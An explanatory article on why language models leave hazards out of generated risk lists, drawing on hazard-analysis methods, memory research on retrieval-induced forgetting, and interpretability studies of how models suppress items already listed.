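# What AI systems leave out when they list hazards, failure modes and risks

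## What a complete hazard list would be, and how a model writes one

Hazard identification is the stage of safety work at which people list what could go wrong with a machine, an industrial process, a piece of software or a policy. Working from this list, engineers rate the hazards, remove the ones they can, guard against others and train staff to work safely around the rest. Specialists have long drawn up such lists in slow, tiring meetings. Engineers, security teams and policy staff now also ask a large language model, a program trained on huge amounts of text to predict how a text continues, and get a list within seconds.

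A reader can check whether each item on that list is real and applies to the site, but can't check an item that is missing. Nobody rates a missing hazard, so the rest of the analysis proceeds as if it were harmless. Collier, Gruss and Abrahams, in *How good are large language models at product risk assessment?*, count hazard identification among the hardest steps in the process for this reason. The problem predates language models. Pasman and Rogers, writing about teams of human experts in *HAZOP*, a paper on chemical plants, call the identification of accident scenarios "an Achilles heel of risk assessment".

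### The terms

A hazard is a condition or event that could lead to harm. The UK's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) gives nearly the same definition in its booklet *Using electric storage batteries safely*. The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) defines the term more narrowly, as a state of the whole system that will lead to a loss under worst-case conditions. Under that definition, a brake failure is only a possible cause of a hazard. The broader definition is more useful for comparing lists, because most lists mix states and causes.

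A failure mode is a particular way a part, a step or a system can fail. A fan, for example, can seize, run too slowly or blow the wrong way. Analysts often calculate risk as the severity of a harm multiplied by how often they expect it to occur.

To score a new hazard list, an evaluator needs a reference list to compare it with. The reference list usually comes from experts or accident records and probably has gaps of its own. Recall is the share of the reference list that the new list contains. Precision is the share of the new list's items that are real and relevant hazards. A high score on one is not evidence of a high score on the other. *HypoSpace* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2025) showed this with puzzles for which a computer can list every correct answer, which nobody can do for the hazards in a factory. On a puzzle with 160 correct answers, three leading models of 2025, GPT-5, Gemini-2.5-Pro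 and Grok-4, gave only correct answers. But they found only 71%, 72% and 58% of the set, respectively, because they used their remaining attempts to repeat earlier answers.

A systematic omission is a gap that recurs in the same kind of item across runs, where a run is one fresh answer from a model that cannot see its earlier answers. Asking the model again may fill random gaps but not systematic ones, though a person can learn to predict the systematic ones. For example, when Chen and colleagues set puzzles that asked for logical formulas to fit some data, seven models found between 17% and 68% of the short formulas and none of the ones with four or five operators.

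### A battery-charging room

A fictional example, with an invented hazard list and invented scores, shows how the arithmetic works. A warehouse has a room where staff charge lead-acid forklift batteries. The reference list for the room has 20 hazards, four in each of five groups. Most of them have counterparts in official or insurers' guidance, such as the HSE booklet, CCOHS's *Forklift Trucks* (from Canada's centre for occupational health and safety) and BHHC Safety Center's *lead acid batteries*. A manager asks a model what could go wrong in the room, and the model's list scores as follows.

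| Group | Hazards on the reference list | Found | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electrical | Metal tool across the terminals; exposed live conductor; leads pulled off while the charger is on; wrong charger for the battery | 4 of 4 | 100% |
| Chemical and explosion | Hydrogen build-up; spark or flame near a charging battery; acid burns; acid mist in the air | 4 of 4 | 100% |
| Mechanical handling | Battery falls from the hoist; battery crushes a hand or foot; strain from lifting; trip over charging leads | 3 of 4 | 75% |
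| Human and organisational | Untrained staff; charger left on after full charge; no maintenance records; fault not passed on at shift change | 1 of 4 | 25% |
| Emergency and surroundings | No eye-rinsing station; no alarm when ventilation fails; acid reaches a drain; parked trucks block the exit | 0 of 4 | 0% |
| All groups | | 12 of 20 | 60% |

The missing handling hazard is the trip over charging leads, and the one human hazard on the model's list is untrained staff.

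This list scores 60% with excellent coverage of electricity and acid and nothing on what happens after an accident. A manager who hears "60%" will picture a list that is a bit thin everywhere, such as one with three, three, two, two and two hazards from the five groups, which would also score 60%. This list may even look better than the evenly thin one, because it thoroughly covers the subjects most people associate with batteries. If it contains only the twelve hazards in the table, its precision is 100%.

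These numbers depend on two judgements: how strictly to match the model's items to the reference list, and which hazards belong on that list. If the model wrote "hydrogen can build up if ventilation is poor", a lenient scorer might count that for the missing ventilation alarm as well, which would raise the bottom group from 0% to 25%. If the room really has 25 hazards, five more than the reference list has, and the model found none of those five, its true recall is 12 in 25, or 48%.

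### Four methods for finding hazards

Engineers have methods for listing hazards that do not rely on what comes to mind. Four of them matter for language models because each can also be used to structure a prompt.

In a hazard and operability study (HAZOP), a team takes one section of a process at a time and combines each quantity in it, such as flow or temperature, with fixed guide words such as "no", "more" and "reverse". Each sensible combination is a deviation from the design, and the team looks for its causes, its consequences and the protections already in place. *HAZOP* (Borrelli, 2015) sets out this loop step by step. In the battery room, combining "no" with "air flow" makes a failed fan an obvious cause to list.

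In failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), the analyst takes each part in turn (the fan, the charger, the hoist) and writes down how it can fail and what would happen as a result. Many analysts then score each failure mode from 1 to 10 on severity, occurrence and detection, and multiply the three scores to rank the failure modes.

A fault tree starts with a failure or an accident and works backwards through the events that could cause it, linking them with "and" or "or". An explosion in the battery room needs enough hydrogen in the air *and* something to ignite it. The hydrogen builds up if the fan stops *or* if the vents are too small for the number of batteries.

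System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) treats safety as a control problem. The analyst maps which person or machine commands which other, then looks for unsafe control actions by asking whether each command could lead to harm if it is missing, if it is given, if it comes too early, too late or out of order, or if it stops too soon or lasts too long. For example, a charger can keep supplying current to a full battery even when no part has broken. This is an unsafe control action because it lasts too long, and HSE warns that charging past that point produces a lot of gas and greatly increases the danger of explosion.

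None of these methods guarantees a complete list, but they do show the analyst which questions nobody has asked yet. Those questions appear as blank cells in a half-finished HAZOP, while a freely written list has nothing to mark them.

### One token at a time

A language model writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, called a logit, and turns the scores into probabilities. If $z_i$ is the logit of token $i$, its probability is

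$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

where $T$, the temperature, is a setting that flattens the probabilities when it is high and sharpens them when it is low. The program then picks a token, adds it to the text and runs the whole calculation again on the longer text. Picking at random in proportion to the probabilities is called sampling. Always taking the most probable token is greedy decoding.

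Suppose the model is about to start a new line of its hazard list and has only three possible openings, with invented logits of 5 for "hydrogen", 4 for "acid" and 1 for "eye-rinsing". At a temperature of 1, their probabilities are about 72%, 27% and 1%, and at a temperature of 2 they are about 57%, 35% and 8%. Greedy decoding would choose "hydrogen" every time. So a model can have learned about a hazard and still rarely list it.

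Raising the temperature did not fix the models' low recall on the hard formula puzzles. Chen and colleagues varied both temperature and top-p, a setting that cuts off the least probable tokens before sampling. Gemini-2.5-Pro's recall stayed between 46% and 50%, and Claude Opus 4's between 17% and 25%. Even with more randomness, the models mostly produced answers from the same region.

A model generates each token from all the text before it, so each hazard it lists depends on the hazards already listed. Earlier hazards can make later ones more likely to concern the same subject, so that one electrical hazard leads to another. Models may also lower the logits of items they have already written, an effect known as suppression. Suppression might also make a model omit hazards it has not yet listed, but this is a hypothesis.

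Models can often complete an answer they would have got wrong if they are given its correct first token. Sok, Yeom and colleagues (2026), in *On the Tip of the Tongue*, put factual questions to 16 open models. In the model they examined token by token, uncertainty was highest at the first token of the answer and dropped sharply after it. They then supplied the correct first token and let each model continue. This corrected between a fifth and a half of the errors, depending on the model, counting only answers at least two tokens long. Supplying a random first token made every model worse.

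The experiment tested single answers to trivia questions, not lists. But a hazard list has a new beginning at every item, so it is reasonable to infer that the same weakness could occur many times in one list.

### Four reasons for a gap

A model can omit a hazard because it lacks the knowledge, because nobody gave it information about the system, because it has the knowledge but did not produce the item, or because it stopped too early. These causes call for quite different remedies, but a reader can't tell them apart from the list alone.

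Lack of knowledge is probably the weakest explanation for what strong models leave out on well-documented subjects, though it is the one most people give. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. To find out whether a model had stored a fact, they gave it the original passage up to the missing name and had it either continue the text or answer a question about it. The smallest model, with 1 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), had not stored 85% of the facts. The figure was 23% for a 27-billion-parameter model of the same family, and between 2% and 5% for GPT-5 and Gemini-3-Pro, which newer models have since overtaken. Safety agencies publish the dangers of battery charging, so a leading model has very likely stored them, but it cannot have stored an incident report that never left the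 company.

Improving a model's general knowledge will not make up for missing information about the system. Under HSE's formula, the inlet and outlet vents of a battery charging room each need an area, in square centimetres, of 0.3 × the number of cells × the overcharging current in amps × a dilution factor, which is 10 for rooms that people enter. Four six-cell batteries at 20 amps therefore need 1,440 square centimetres for each vent. If the real vents measure 700, the room has a serious hazard, but a model that knows only that "we charge forklift batteries" can at best make a general remark about ventilation. Human teams also rely on local knowledge. According to Pasman and Rogers, Trevor Kletz, one of the engineers present when HAZOP was first developed, cautioned about automating the method because some serious hazards come from conditions that do not appear on the plant diagram and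 that only somebody on the team knows about.

A model also leaves out some items that it has stored. In the study by Calderon and colleagues, the strongest models failed to answer reliably on 26% to 34% of the facts when they did not write out their reasoning first. When they did, they still missed 11% to 12% that they had stored. The failures were mostly on obscure facts. Gemini-3-Pro had stored 99.5% of the facts from popular Wikipedia pages and 94.5% of those from rarely visited ones, but it could directly produce 85% of the stored popular facts and only 63% of the stored obscure ones. *Inside-Out* (Gekhman, Ben-David and colleagues, 2025) found extreme cases in which a model ranked the right answer above every wrong candidate but failed to generate it in 1,000 attempts.

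If models recall hazards the way they recall facts, they should most often omit the ones people seldom write about, even when they would recognise them at once. That would fit the battery room example, where the model covers hydrogen but leaves out the blocked exit. But the percentages for factual questions do not apply to hazard lists, because a request for hazards has dozens of right answers, while a question about a band's first gig has only one.

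Stopping too early is the most ordinary of the four. Chen and colleagues gave three models a puzzle with exactly 40 correct formulas and had them explain their reasoning. Gemini-2.5-Pro stopped at 23, Grok-4 at 22 and GPT-4o at 9. The first two ended with wording to the effect that the list was sufficient, while GPT-4o's text presented its nine as the result of an exhaustive search. The test covered only one puzzle and three models that are now old, but a reader may well take such a confident ending as evidence that the list is complete. *Toward Faithful and Complete Answer Construction from a Single Document* (2026) offers the explanation that a model without a predefined skeleton has no principled way to determine whether a list is complete, so it would leave things out even with unlimited room to write. When room is limited, a model may also cut a long list short even though it has implicitly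 recognised further cases.

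## Why recalling some items makes people miss others

People also leave out things they know. *Retrieval as a Self-limiting Process* (Bjork, Bjork and Caughey, 2007) describes a 1966 experiment by Tulving and Pearlstone in which people studied a list of words sorted into categories. Those who were then given the category names as hints wrote down significantly more words than those who weren't. The people without hints evidently had more words in memory than they wrote down.

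Psychologists call such a hint a cue. Each word a person remembers often acts as a cue for the next one, but remembering some items can also make a person miss others from the same set. Researchers have shown this with three kinds of experiment.

### Output interference

Output interference means that the more items a person recalls, the less likely they are to recall others. For example, when people are tested on a list of words one category at a time, they recall fewer words from the categories tested later. Henry Roediger argued in *Inhibiting effects of recall* (1974) that this explains at least part of the gap between what people have stored in memory and what they can recall.

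Bäuml (1998), in *Strong items get suppressed, weak items do not*, measured the effect in 80 students, who studied lists with six words per category. Three were moderately typical. The other three were either "strong" words, which people readily name when they hear the category, or "weak" ones, which they seldom name. After counting backwards in sevens for half a minute, the students saw the category name with the first letters of three of the words, then with those of the other three. Bäuml swapped the order to compare how well students recalled the same kind of word when it was tested first and when it was tested second.

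Students remembered 74.4% of the strong words when these came first and 68.8% when they came second. Recall of the moderate words also fell by five to eight percentage points. But students remembered 59.3% of the weak words when these came first and 62.5% when they came second, a difference small enough to be chance.

A loss of 5.6 points is small, about one strong word in eighteen. But it came after only three other words, and earlier studies that Bäuml cites found that the chance of remembering an item depends on how late it comes in the test.

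### Part-list cuing

People who are shown some items from a list remember the rest less well, an effect called part-list cuing. Norman Slamecka discovered it in 1968 while trying to show the opposite. He assumed that the words on a list become linked in memory, so seeing some of them should help people recall the others. He gave one group part of the list as cues and another group no cues, then compared how many of the remaining words each group remembered. The group with cues did slightly but consistently worse, whether it saw a small or a large part of the list. According to Bjork and colleagues, Slamecka later wrote of being "annoyingly disappointed", and after six more experiments he gave up the idea of direct links between the words.

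This seems to contradict the 1966 experiment, where cues helped. Roediger worked out the difference in *Inhibition in recall from cueing with recall targets* (1973) by giving some people only category names and others the names plus a few words from each category. Those given the extra words remembered fewer of the remaining ones, and the loss grew with the number of words supplied. His explanation was that a cue helps when it leads to a category the person would not otherwise have reached, but further examples from a category already reached make the remaining words harder to recall. When Roediger and two colleagues gave people more time, those with cues still did not catch up.

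The effect also occurs with lists that people haven't just studied. When people try to name as many US states as they can, they name fewer if they see some of the states first.

### Retrieval-induced forgetting

Both of these effects appear within a single test. *Remembering Can Cause Forgetting* (Anderson, Bjork and Bjork, 1994) examines whether the damage to recall lasts. In its first experiment, 36 students went through study, practice and test stages.

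The students first read pairs such as "Fruit – Orange" for five seconds each, with six words from each of eight categories. They then practised three of the six words in half of the categories by completing hints such as "Fruit – Or" from memory. They did this three times for each word, with other hints in between. After 20 minutes on an unrelated reasoning task, they took a surprise test. They saw each category name and had 30 seconds to write down every word they remembered from it.

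The practice stage creates three kinds of words. Orange is a practised word. Banana is an unpractised word from a practised category. Rifle comes from a category that the student did not practise, so it serves as a baseline for how much students would remember without any practice.

*Semantic integration as a boundary condition on inhibitory processes in episodic retrieval* (Goodmon and Anderson, 2011) used the same kind of design, and the table gives both sets of results.

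| Share of words remembered | Practised | Baseline | Unpractised, from a practised category |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anderson and colleagues, strong words | 81.0% | 56.0% | 40.3% |
| Anderson and colleagues, weak words | 66.2% | 41.0% | 34.7% |
| Anderson and colleagues, all words | 73.6% | 48.4% | 37.5% |
| Goodmon and Anderson | 81% | 68% | 55% |

In the last row, practice raised memory for the practised words by 81 − 68 = 13 points. Retrieval-induced forgetting is the drop in memory for their unpractised neighbours, which practice lowered by 68 − 55 = 13 points, about a fifth of the baseline.

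Counting how many words people remember would not reveal the loss. If half the words in a category get practice, these figures average (81 + 55) / 2 = 68% for the whole category, the same as the baseline, so practice has changed which words people remember but not how many. In the 1994 experiment, students even remembered more words from the practised categories, about 3.3 out of six against 2.9 in the others, although they were less likely to remember the unpractised words in those categories than words in the other categories.

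### Three explanations

Psychologists agree that these effects exist but disagree about what causes them. *Tracing memory suppression and transformation*, a recent review, describes the mechanism of retrieval-induced forgetting as still under debate.

One candidate is competition from strengthened items, or blocking. On this view all the memories attached to a cue compete, and the chance that item $i$ comes to mind is its strength $s_i$ as a share of the total:

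$$P(i) = \frac{s_i}{\sum_j s_j}$$

In 1973 Rundus built a model of recall based on this rule. In the model, recalling an item makes it stronger, and the same item can come to mind again. A person who recalls nothing new several times in a row gives up on the category.

If four fruits each have an invented strength of 1 in memory, each has a 25% chance of coming to mind. Naming "orange" raises its strength to 3, which gives it a 50% chance of coming up again and leaves each of the others with about 17%. If repeats add no further strength, someone who gives up after three in a row has a 12.5% chance (0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5) of stopping with only orange on the list. The chance would have been 1.6% if orange had stayed at its original strength. The other three fruits are as strong in memory as before, but they are less likely to be recalled because orange is now stronger.

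The second candidate is active inhibition, which *A progress report on the inhibitory account of retrieval-induced forgetting* (Storm and Levy, 2012) describes as a process that resolves competition between memories. The hint "Fruit – Or" brings banana to mind as well as orange. On this account, the person automatically suppresses banana in order to select orange, and banana is then harder to recall for some time.

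The third is disruption of the person's own retrieval order, which researchers mainly use to explain part-list cuing. People who study a list plan an order for recalling it. Seeing a few random items from the list as cues forces them into a different order, so they miss items they would otherwise have recalled.

Blocking and inhibition predict different patterns of forgetting. Under the ratio rule, weak words should lose at least as large a share of their chances of recall as strong ones. But in the 1994 experiment, strong words lost 28% of their baseline and weak words only 15%. Bäuml's students also forgot strong words and kept weak ones. Inhibition can explain this because a person trying to recall orange thinks of banana and has to set it aside, but usually doesn't think of guava. The pattern may not hold for the very strongest words, though. In *Interactive Influence of Item Competitive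 Strength and Inhibition Ability on Retrieval‐Induced Forgetting*, a recognition test showed clear forgetting of medium-strength words, but forgetting of high-strength words only among participants who were good at inhibition.

Bjork and colleagues review several other results that are hard to explain by blocking. If people practise in the other direction, completing "Fr – Orange" with "Fruit", their memory for orange benefits just as much, but they do not forget the other fruits. In another experiment, people searched for a metal beginning with "Mu". Because none exists, they retrieved and strengthened nothing, yet they later remembered fewer of the metals they had studied. Practising "Red – Blood" also makes it harder to remember "radish" even when the test cue is "Food", where blood is not an obvious competitor. Critics have disputed the logic of this last test.

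The act of retrieving a memory seems to make people miss others, and the memory's added strength alone doesn't seem to explain the effect. If it did, extra study should also block other memories, since it strengthens a memory too. In a 1966 experiment by DaPolito, which Anderson and colleagues cite, people learned two answers to the same cue. Seeing the first answer three times instead of once raised memory for it from 49% to 82%, but memory for the second answer barely changed, from 30% to 32%.

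One argument that some researchers have made for inhibition and against blocking is weak. They point out that the people who gain most from practice are not reliably the ones who forget most. But Raaijmakers (2016), in *On testing the strength independence assumption in retrieval-induced forgetting*, simulated a memory without inhibition and found that it would also be unlikely to produce a significant correlation between the two.

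Part-list cuing probably has more than one cause. If the cues only disrupt people's plan for recalling the list, people should recover once the cues are gone. *The Many Faces of Part-List Cuing* (Lehmer and Bäuml, 2018) reports that recovery depends on how people studied the list. People who had tied the words together, such as by learning them in a fixed order, recovered, but those who had gone through the list once without any particular method did not, which fits inhibition better.

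The evidence favours inhibition as the explanation for retrieval-induced forgetting, and a mixture of inhibition and disruption for part-list cuing. The cause of output interference is less settled. Bäuml attributes it to inhibition, but Bjork and colleagues only speculated that this was the cause, and in 2007 they still called Rundus's model the dominant explanation.

The disagreement matters for how to recover the missing items. Taking the examples away and starting again should work if disruption caused the omissions, but may not be enough if inhibition did.

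### When the effects shrink or reverse

Links between the items offer the best protection against this forgetting. In four experiments, Goodmon and Anderson found strong forgetting of unpractised words when they had few associations with the practised words, and none when they had many. With close enough links, practising one item can even help people recall another. Bjork and colleagues describe a study in which people read an article about toucans, which are related to woodpeckers and sleep in holes woodpeckers make. Answering a question about where toucans sleep made people better at answering a later question about which birds toucans are related to.

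Storm, Bjork and Bjork (2012) found that retrieval-induced forgetting can last as long as a week, but that it disappears if people see the unpractised items from time to time during practice.

Part-list cues, a few words from a list that people have studied, can help them remember the rest when they no longer have the original learning situation in mind. In experiments that Lehmer and Bäuml review, the cues impaired memory a few minutes after study but improved it after 48 hours. The cues probably helped by bringing back the original situation. People who had linked the words closely while studying did not benefit while they could see the cues, but they did on a second test without them.

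### Remembering as foraging

The experiments so far mostly concern recall within one category. *Optimal Foraging in Semantic Memory* (Hills, Jones and Todd, 2012) studied how people move from one group of items to another. Participants named as many animals as they could in three minutes. People do this in clusters, such as several pets, then several African animals, then a few fish.

The three researchers compared this to an animal feeding on berry bushes. Berries take longer to find as a bush empties, but moving to the next bush also takes time. According to the marginal value theorem, a rule from ecology, the best time to leave is when the rate of finding berries on the current bush drops to the average rate for the whole trip, including the time spent moving. Suppose a person names one animal every four seconds on average, and the pets come to mind after one second, then two, then four.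 The next pet will probably take longer than four seconds, so it is time to try another cluster.

Participants' answers slowed down before they switched, and the timing of the switches was consistent with the rule. Those who followed it more closely named more animals. They weren't necessarily calculating rates, though. Rundus's model has a cruder rule, giving up after several failures in a row, which would also make people leave a cluster when it runs low.

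The rule maximises the number of animals named in a limited time by leaving some animals in every cluster unnamed. This is sensible in a naming game but works less well for listing hazards, because the hazard left out may be the most serious one in its group.

### Predictions for hazard lists

In the experiments above, people recalled items from studied word lists, short texts and everyday knowledge such as animals and US states. Nobody had to list hazards, so any conclusion about hazards is an inference.

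The first prediction is that naming some hazards makes related ones harder to recall. Somebody who has written "battery falls from the hoist" and "strain from lifting" should find it a little harder to think of tripping over the charging leads. The closest evidence comes from studies of general knowledge, since recalling general knowledge is more like listing hazards than recalling a memorised list is. Anderson and colleagues cite experiments in which people who named several members of a category in quick succession became slower at naming further ones and failed more often. *Does retrieving a memory insulate it against memory inhibition?* also notes that retrieval-induced forgetting affects knowledge that participants never studied in the laboratory.

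If people recall hazards the way they recall words, output interference should mostly make them miss fairly familiar hazards, not obscure ones. It would then be a poor explanation for a list that covers the familiar dangers and leaves out the rare ones. People should also miss fewer hazards when the hazards are closely linked. Hydrogen and sparks contribute to the same explosion, so thinking of one may well help a person think of the other. Hazards that merely share a heading are less likely to prompt each other in this way.

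The second prediction is that giving people examples makes them miss other items. People should list fewer other chemical hazards on a form that says "Chemical hazards (for example, acid burns and hydrogen)" than on one that says only "Chemical hazards", and a reviewer who starts from a ready-made list may also miss more. Experiments with studied word lists support this well, but the evidence from general knowledge is mixed. People found it harder to name states after seeing some of them. However, Anderson and colleagues also cite a 1983 experiment by Blaxton and Neely in which seeing and quickly naming several members of a category made it easier for people to come up with another. For hazards, then, the effect is plausible but far from certain, and an example may still be worth giving if people would otherwise misunderstand the heading.

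The third prediction is that people will list whole groups of hazards late or not at all. Someone who starts with electrical hazards and moves on to acid may run out of time or patience before reaching emergencies. In Rundus's model, people stop after they have found nothing new in several categories in a row, even if they have not tried every category.

Headings can help with this, but an incomplete set can make it worse. Roediger, in *Recall as a self-limiting process* (1978), gave people the names of only some of the categories on a list they had studied. They remembered more from those categories than people given no names did, and less from the other categories. The more categories he named, the greater this loss became. Bjork and colleagues explain that people had more trouble recalling the unnamed categories, but their memory for the words in those categories was not impaired. If the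 same is true of hazards, a form with headings for electricity, chemicals and handling would make people less likely to think of emergencies, though they could still list the blocked exit and the missing eyewash station once somebody mentioned emergencies.

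## What a language model does to items it has already listed

Unlike a person recalling a list, a language model generates each token from text that includes everything it has written so far. But whatever made "hydrogen build-up" a probable first hazard also makes it a probable second one, so something has to stop the model from listing it again. Researchers have found part of that mechanism in small models.

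A language model passes text through a stack of layers, each with two parts. Attention heads bring information from earlier tokens to the position where the model is about to write. The MLP (multilayer perceptron) works on one position at a time and supplies much of the stored knowledge. Both parts add their output to a running total, from which the model calculates its logits after the last layer. Researchers can also apply that final calculation to the output of a single layer or head. This technique, called the logit lens, shows roughly which tokens' logits that layer or head raises or lowers.

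### Copy suppression in GPT-2

The idea of suppression comes from *Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023), which found that one attention head in GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI model, mostly stops the model from repeating words. Given the phrase "All's fair in love and", for example, earlier layers predict "love" as the next word because it has just occurred. In response, the head attends to the "love" in the phrase and lowers the word's logit, which makes "war" more probable.

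The head therefore acts on a word only if the word is already in the text and earlier layers are predicting it again. To see how much of the head's behaviour this explains, the researchers removed everything else the head does, and about 77% of its effect on the model's predictions remained.

The head also lowers words that resemble the repeated one. In 42% of the cases examined, the head lowered another token most, but the repeated word was still among the ten it lowered most. In 90% of those cases, the top token was a variant of the repeated word, such as its plural, its capitalised form or a word with the same root, like "driver" for "drive". A similar head might lower "charging" after a model has written "charger". The result gives no reason to think that writing "acid burns" would lower "eye-rinsing station", which is related in meaning but not in form.

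McDougall and colleagues also found signs of copy suppression in GPT-2 Medium and, more weakly, in the Pythia family of models. They offered several theories about why such heads develop during training but did not settle the question. One theory is that the heads correct for earlier layers, which tend to copy recent words.

### Raising every answer, then lowering the used ones

Yan and Jia (2025), in *Promote, Suppress, Iterate*, studied models that were writing lists, whereas GPT-2 Small was continuing ordinary text. They had two open models, Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct, list three cities in a country, three songs by an artist or three films with an actor. They used greedy decoding and kept only the lists with three correct items. About 70% of the city lists passed, but only 10% to 15% of the song and film lists did, partly because titles had to match the dataset exactly.

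Asked for three cities in China, both models wrote Beijing, Shanghai and Guangzhou. To study the second answer, the researchers gave a model the text up to the point where "Shanghai" would begin, then used the logit lens to follow all three cities through the layers. Averaged over both models and all three datasets, the process has four steps:

1. In the middle layers, attention brings the subject, China, to the position where the next answer will go.
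2. From the middle layers onwards, the MLPs raise the logits of all three cities, including Beijing, which is already on the list.
3. From about layer 28 of 32, attention to "Beijing" lowers that city's logit, and the MLPs lower it further.
4. In the final layers, both parts raise the answers again, especially the unused ones, and Shanghai gets the highest logit.

The same thing happens at the third answer, with both Beijing and Shanghai lowered. The models evidently bring up the whole set of cities each time and push the used ones back down near the end, rather than keeping a separate store of unused cities.

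Yan and Jia also checked that the earlier answers influence the next one. They added random noise to the model's representation of those answers, which disrupted its prediction, and then restored the clean values in selected parts of the model. Restoring the most important parts raised the probability of the next answer by about 55 percentage points.

### Earlier answers also help new ones

Yan and Jia found that an earlier answer lowers its own logit but raises those of new answers, although by less than the subject does. When they blocked attention from the position of the next answer to an earlier answer, the MLPs there no longer received information from it and gave lower logits to the answers still to come. Yan and Jia suggest that the model may be reusing work it did for the earlier answer. The lowering of an earlier answer's own logit looks a little like inhibition in people, but in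 people, recalling "orange" also makes "banana" harder to recall. If the models worked in the same way, having "Beijing" on the list would make "Shanghai" less likely.

Language models become less likely to produce items they have already listed and somewhat more likely to produce related ones. This is the strongest evidence against equating suppression in models with forgetting in people.

In the paper's appendix, Yan and Jia counted how often each attention head strongly raised the subject or any of the three answers, and how often it strongly lowered any of them. Heads that often did one also tended to do the other. Yan and Jia concluded that recall and suppression may not be independent, in which case suppressing many used items could conceivably interfere with recalling new ones. But the correlation is weak evidence of interference. A head that raises Shanghai and lowers Beijing adds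 to both counts, even though the list requires both effects. A head that has large effects on city names in general also adds to both.

A bigger gap in the evidence is that Yan and Jia tracked only answers that the models went on to give. They did not measure what happened to Shenzhen or Chengdu, which the models could have listed but didn't. If suppression harms unlisted items, the harm is most likely to show up in answers like these. The lists also had only three items, all correct, and each combination of model and dataset had a single prompt template, so the results don't show what happens to the fortieth hazard on a list.

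The measurements also used only the first token of each answer. San Francisco and San Diego would look the same if both begin with the token "San", so making one less likely would make the other less likely too. This could make the model less likely to list a new city or hazard whose name starts with the same word as one already listed.

Models still repeat some words they have already used, though. *France or Spain or Germany or France* (2026) tested 12 models on sentences whose meaning sometimes called for repeating a country named earlier. The models generally repeated a country when the meaning called for it and not otherwise, although the smallest models did worse. A model that can make this distinction may well write "ventilation" again when it needs to describe a second ventilation hazard.

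Lowering a word's logit also does not remove the idea behind it. In *The Attentional White Bear Effect in Transformer Language Models* (2026), researchers told models not to mention certain concepts. The researchers could often still detect the forbidden concept in a model's internal activity, and the answers moved towards related subjects. Models told not to mention self-harm, for example, often wrote about crisis management and safety planning. Being told to avoid a subject differs from having already listed it, but this result too suggests that a suppressed item can keep drawing the text towards related subjects.

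### Moving from one group to the next

If items already listed make related ones more likely to follow, models should stay on one subject for longer than people do. Lacosse, Duarte and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Emerging Human-like Strategies for Semantic Memory Foraging in Large Language Models*, using an animal-naming task designed to study how people search their memory. They compared 681 human lists with 2,285 lists from Llama 3 models of 1 to 70 billion parameters. They gave each model the first animal from a human list and compared sequences of 35 animals. On average, people moved to a different group, such as from pets to sea creatures, at 55% of the steps (about 19 times per sequence), and the models did so at 40% (about 14 times).

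Larger commercial models show a similar tendency. Paris-Colombo, Cabral-Carvalho and Toro-Hernández (2026), in *Comparing Semantic Navigation in Humans and Large Language Models*, compared lists of animals from 82 people with lists of similar length from GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which newer models have since replaced. In all three models' lists, consecutive animals were closer in meaning than in people's lists, and the animals covered a narrower range of meaning overall. The researchers also tried eight temperatures from 0 to 1. Some settings matched people on one measure or another, but none matched them on all three measures.

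These two studies show that models stay in a group for longer, but they don't show why models leave it. In *Signatures of Semantic Search in the Activations of Large Language Models*, Leckie, Todd and Foster (2026) looked for the cause inside five open models with 2 to 9 billion parameters. For four of them, they used the Jacobian lens, a newer method related to the logit lens that estimates which words a middle layer is preparing the model to write. At each step, they counted how many of the 25 most active words belonged to the current group and were not yet on the list.

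Suppose a model is naming sea animals, and "shark", "whale" and "squid" are among its 25 most active words. As it lists them, fewer sea animals remain among the most active words, and the model becomes more likely to switch to another group. In the middle layers, the number remaining correlated with switching at −0.33 to −0.41, depending on the model.

A simpler explanation would be that the model moves on because few animals of that kind exist. To test this, Leckie and colleagues compared how well the number of active animals and the number left in the whole group predicted switching. In Gemma-2-9B, the number of active animals was the better predictor through most of the layers. In two other models, it was clearly better only in the last fifth of the layers, and in Qwen2.5-7B its advantage was not statistically reliable in any layer. So there is good evidence that models switch as a group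 runs low, but the evidence that the active items matter most comes mainly from one model.

The researchers also tracked words that describe whole groups, such as "water" and "Africa". These words became more active before the model switched to the matching group. Words for other groups also became more active, but their activity dropped sharply at the switch and rose again afterwards. Leckie and colleagues suggest that the groups compete and the winner suppresses the rest, though they did not test this directly. Of the effects in these studies, this is the closest to suppression of something the model has not yet listed. It also appears to be temporary, so it might delay a group without removing it from the list.

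The researchers did show that they could control switching. They compared steps just before a switch with steps within a group and found a pattern of internal activity that distinguished the two. Adding this pattern at one layer while Gemma-2-9B was writing raised its switch rate from 0.29 to 0.70, and subtracting it lowered the rate to 0.07. In every model, steering at the most effective layers had a significantly larger effect than random changes of the same size. Subtraction worked less well in one of the Llama models, and the researchers do not know why.

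Steering changed how often a model switched, but not necessarily how complete its list was. In the sample that Leckie and colleagues print for the lowered switch rate, the model stays among familiar farm animals and pets, and the 21 animals it names include cow and goat four times each. The sample for the raised rate ranges much more widely, from octopus to firefly, but also contains a repeat.

### Penalties added by the software

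The software that runs a model can also lower the logits of used tokens by a fixed rule. OpenAI's *Advanced usage* page describes two such settings in its Chat Completions interface, the presence penalty and the frequency penalty. If $z_i$ is the logit of token $i$, the rule is

$$z_i' = z_i - c_i\,\alpha_{\text{frequency}} - [c_i > 0]\,\alpha_{\text{presence}}$$

where $c_i$ is the number of times the model has already written the token, and $[c_i > 0]$ is 1 if it has written it at least once and 0 if not. The presence penalty is therefore a one-off reduction, while the frequency penalty grows with each use. Eye AI's *Parameter details* recommends values of about 0.1 to 1 for reducing repetition somewhat, and warns that values up to 2 can noticeably lower the quality of the text.

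Suppose both penalties are 0.5 and a model has listed "loss of power", "loss of hoist control" and "loss of maintenance records". It has used the token "loss" three times, so the token's logit falls by 3 × 0.5 + 0.5 = 2.0. At a temperature of 1, this multiplies the token's odds by $e^{-2}$, or about 0.14. If "loss" had a 30% chance of starting the next item, it now has about 5.5%. Because the rule counts tokens rather than hazards, it penalises "loss of ventilation", which is not on the list yet, but would not penalise "failed fan".

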